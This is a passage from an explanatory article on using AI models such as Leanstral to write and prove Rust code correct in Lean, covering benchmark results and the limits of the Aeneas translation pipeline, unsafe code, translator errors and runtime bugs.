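In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave models 423 specifications and had them write code for each and prove it correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95% when allowed up to 50 calls per task. Yao concludes that researchers need harder benchmarks taken from modern code.

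Neither Klaus and colleagues nor Lwin tested Leanstral on software, so Mistral's two cases are still the main evidence of what it can do there. The developer of OpenATP, a tool for running different provers, wrote on Hacker News that Claude Code and Codex had so far done better than Leanstral. That is one person's experience, but general-purpose models have also overtaken Leanstral on PutnamBench.

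All these benchmarks supply the specification, so they show that writing a proof has become cheap when someone has already stated exactly what to prove. Mistral's bug search tests the harder task of working out what the code is supposed to do, and Leanstral was wrong about roughly three-quarters of the properties it flagged.

### What the pipeline doesn't cover

Aeneas can translate only safe Rust code, which follows all the compiler's rules about memory. Code marked `unsafe` can also use five operations that the compiler doesn't check. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* lists them, including following a raw pointer, a memory address that may no longer hold valid data. Memory bugs are most likely in unsafe code, so the pipeline can't check the code that contains some of the most dangerous ones.

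Klaus and colleagues also found that Aeneas could not translate functions written to work with many types at once, or calls to packages outside the project. Runtime Verification notes in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that newer versions may have closed some of these gaps. A small library such as varinteger, which does no input or output, is close to ideal for this method, unlike a web server that depends on dozens of packages.

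When the tool could not translate a function, Klaus and colleagues rewrote its mathematical core in simpler Rust and verified that. In one such function, they proved that none of the 13 arithmetic operations could overflow if the inputs stayed within stated limits. But Lean checked only the simpler version. The engineers had to judge for themselves whether it did the same as the original, and Lean would not catch a bug in the code they left out.

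The translation from Rust to Lean also has to be right. Lean's kernel checks only the Lean code, so if a translator represents an operation wrongly, Lean can accept a theorem that is false of the Rust program. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found differences of this kind in Hax's translations. This is a minor problem for bug reports, because an engineer can run the Rust program on the suspicious input. A proof that the code is correct provides no such input to test, so it depends much more on the translator.

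Even verified code depends on other software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how fuzzing a verified Lean implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, a bug in a part of the program that had no specification could also make it stop responding. Neither bug contradicted the proofs. A Rust program doesn't need Lean's runtime to run, but it depends on Rust's compiler and libraries in the same way.

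Engineers are still responsible for the specification. Leanstral can save time by drafting it, but someone who knows what the program is for has to correct the draft. Even during the free period, a private copy of the model was safer for confidential code, because the Labs terms let Mistral train on what users sent.
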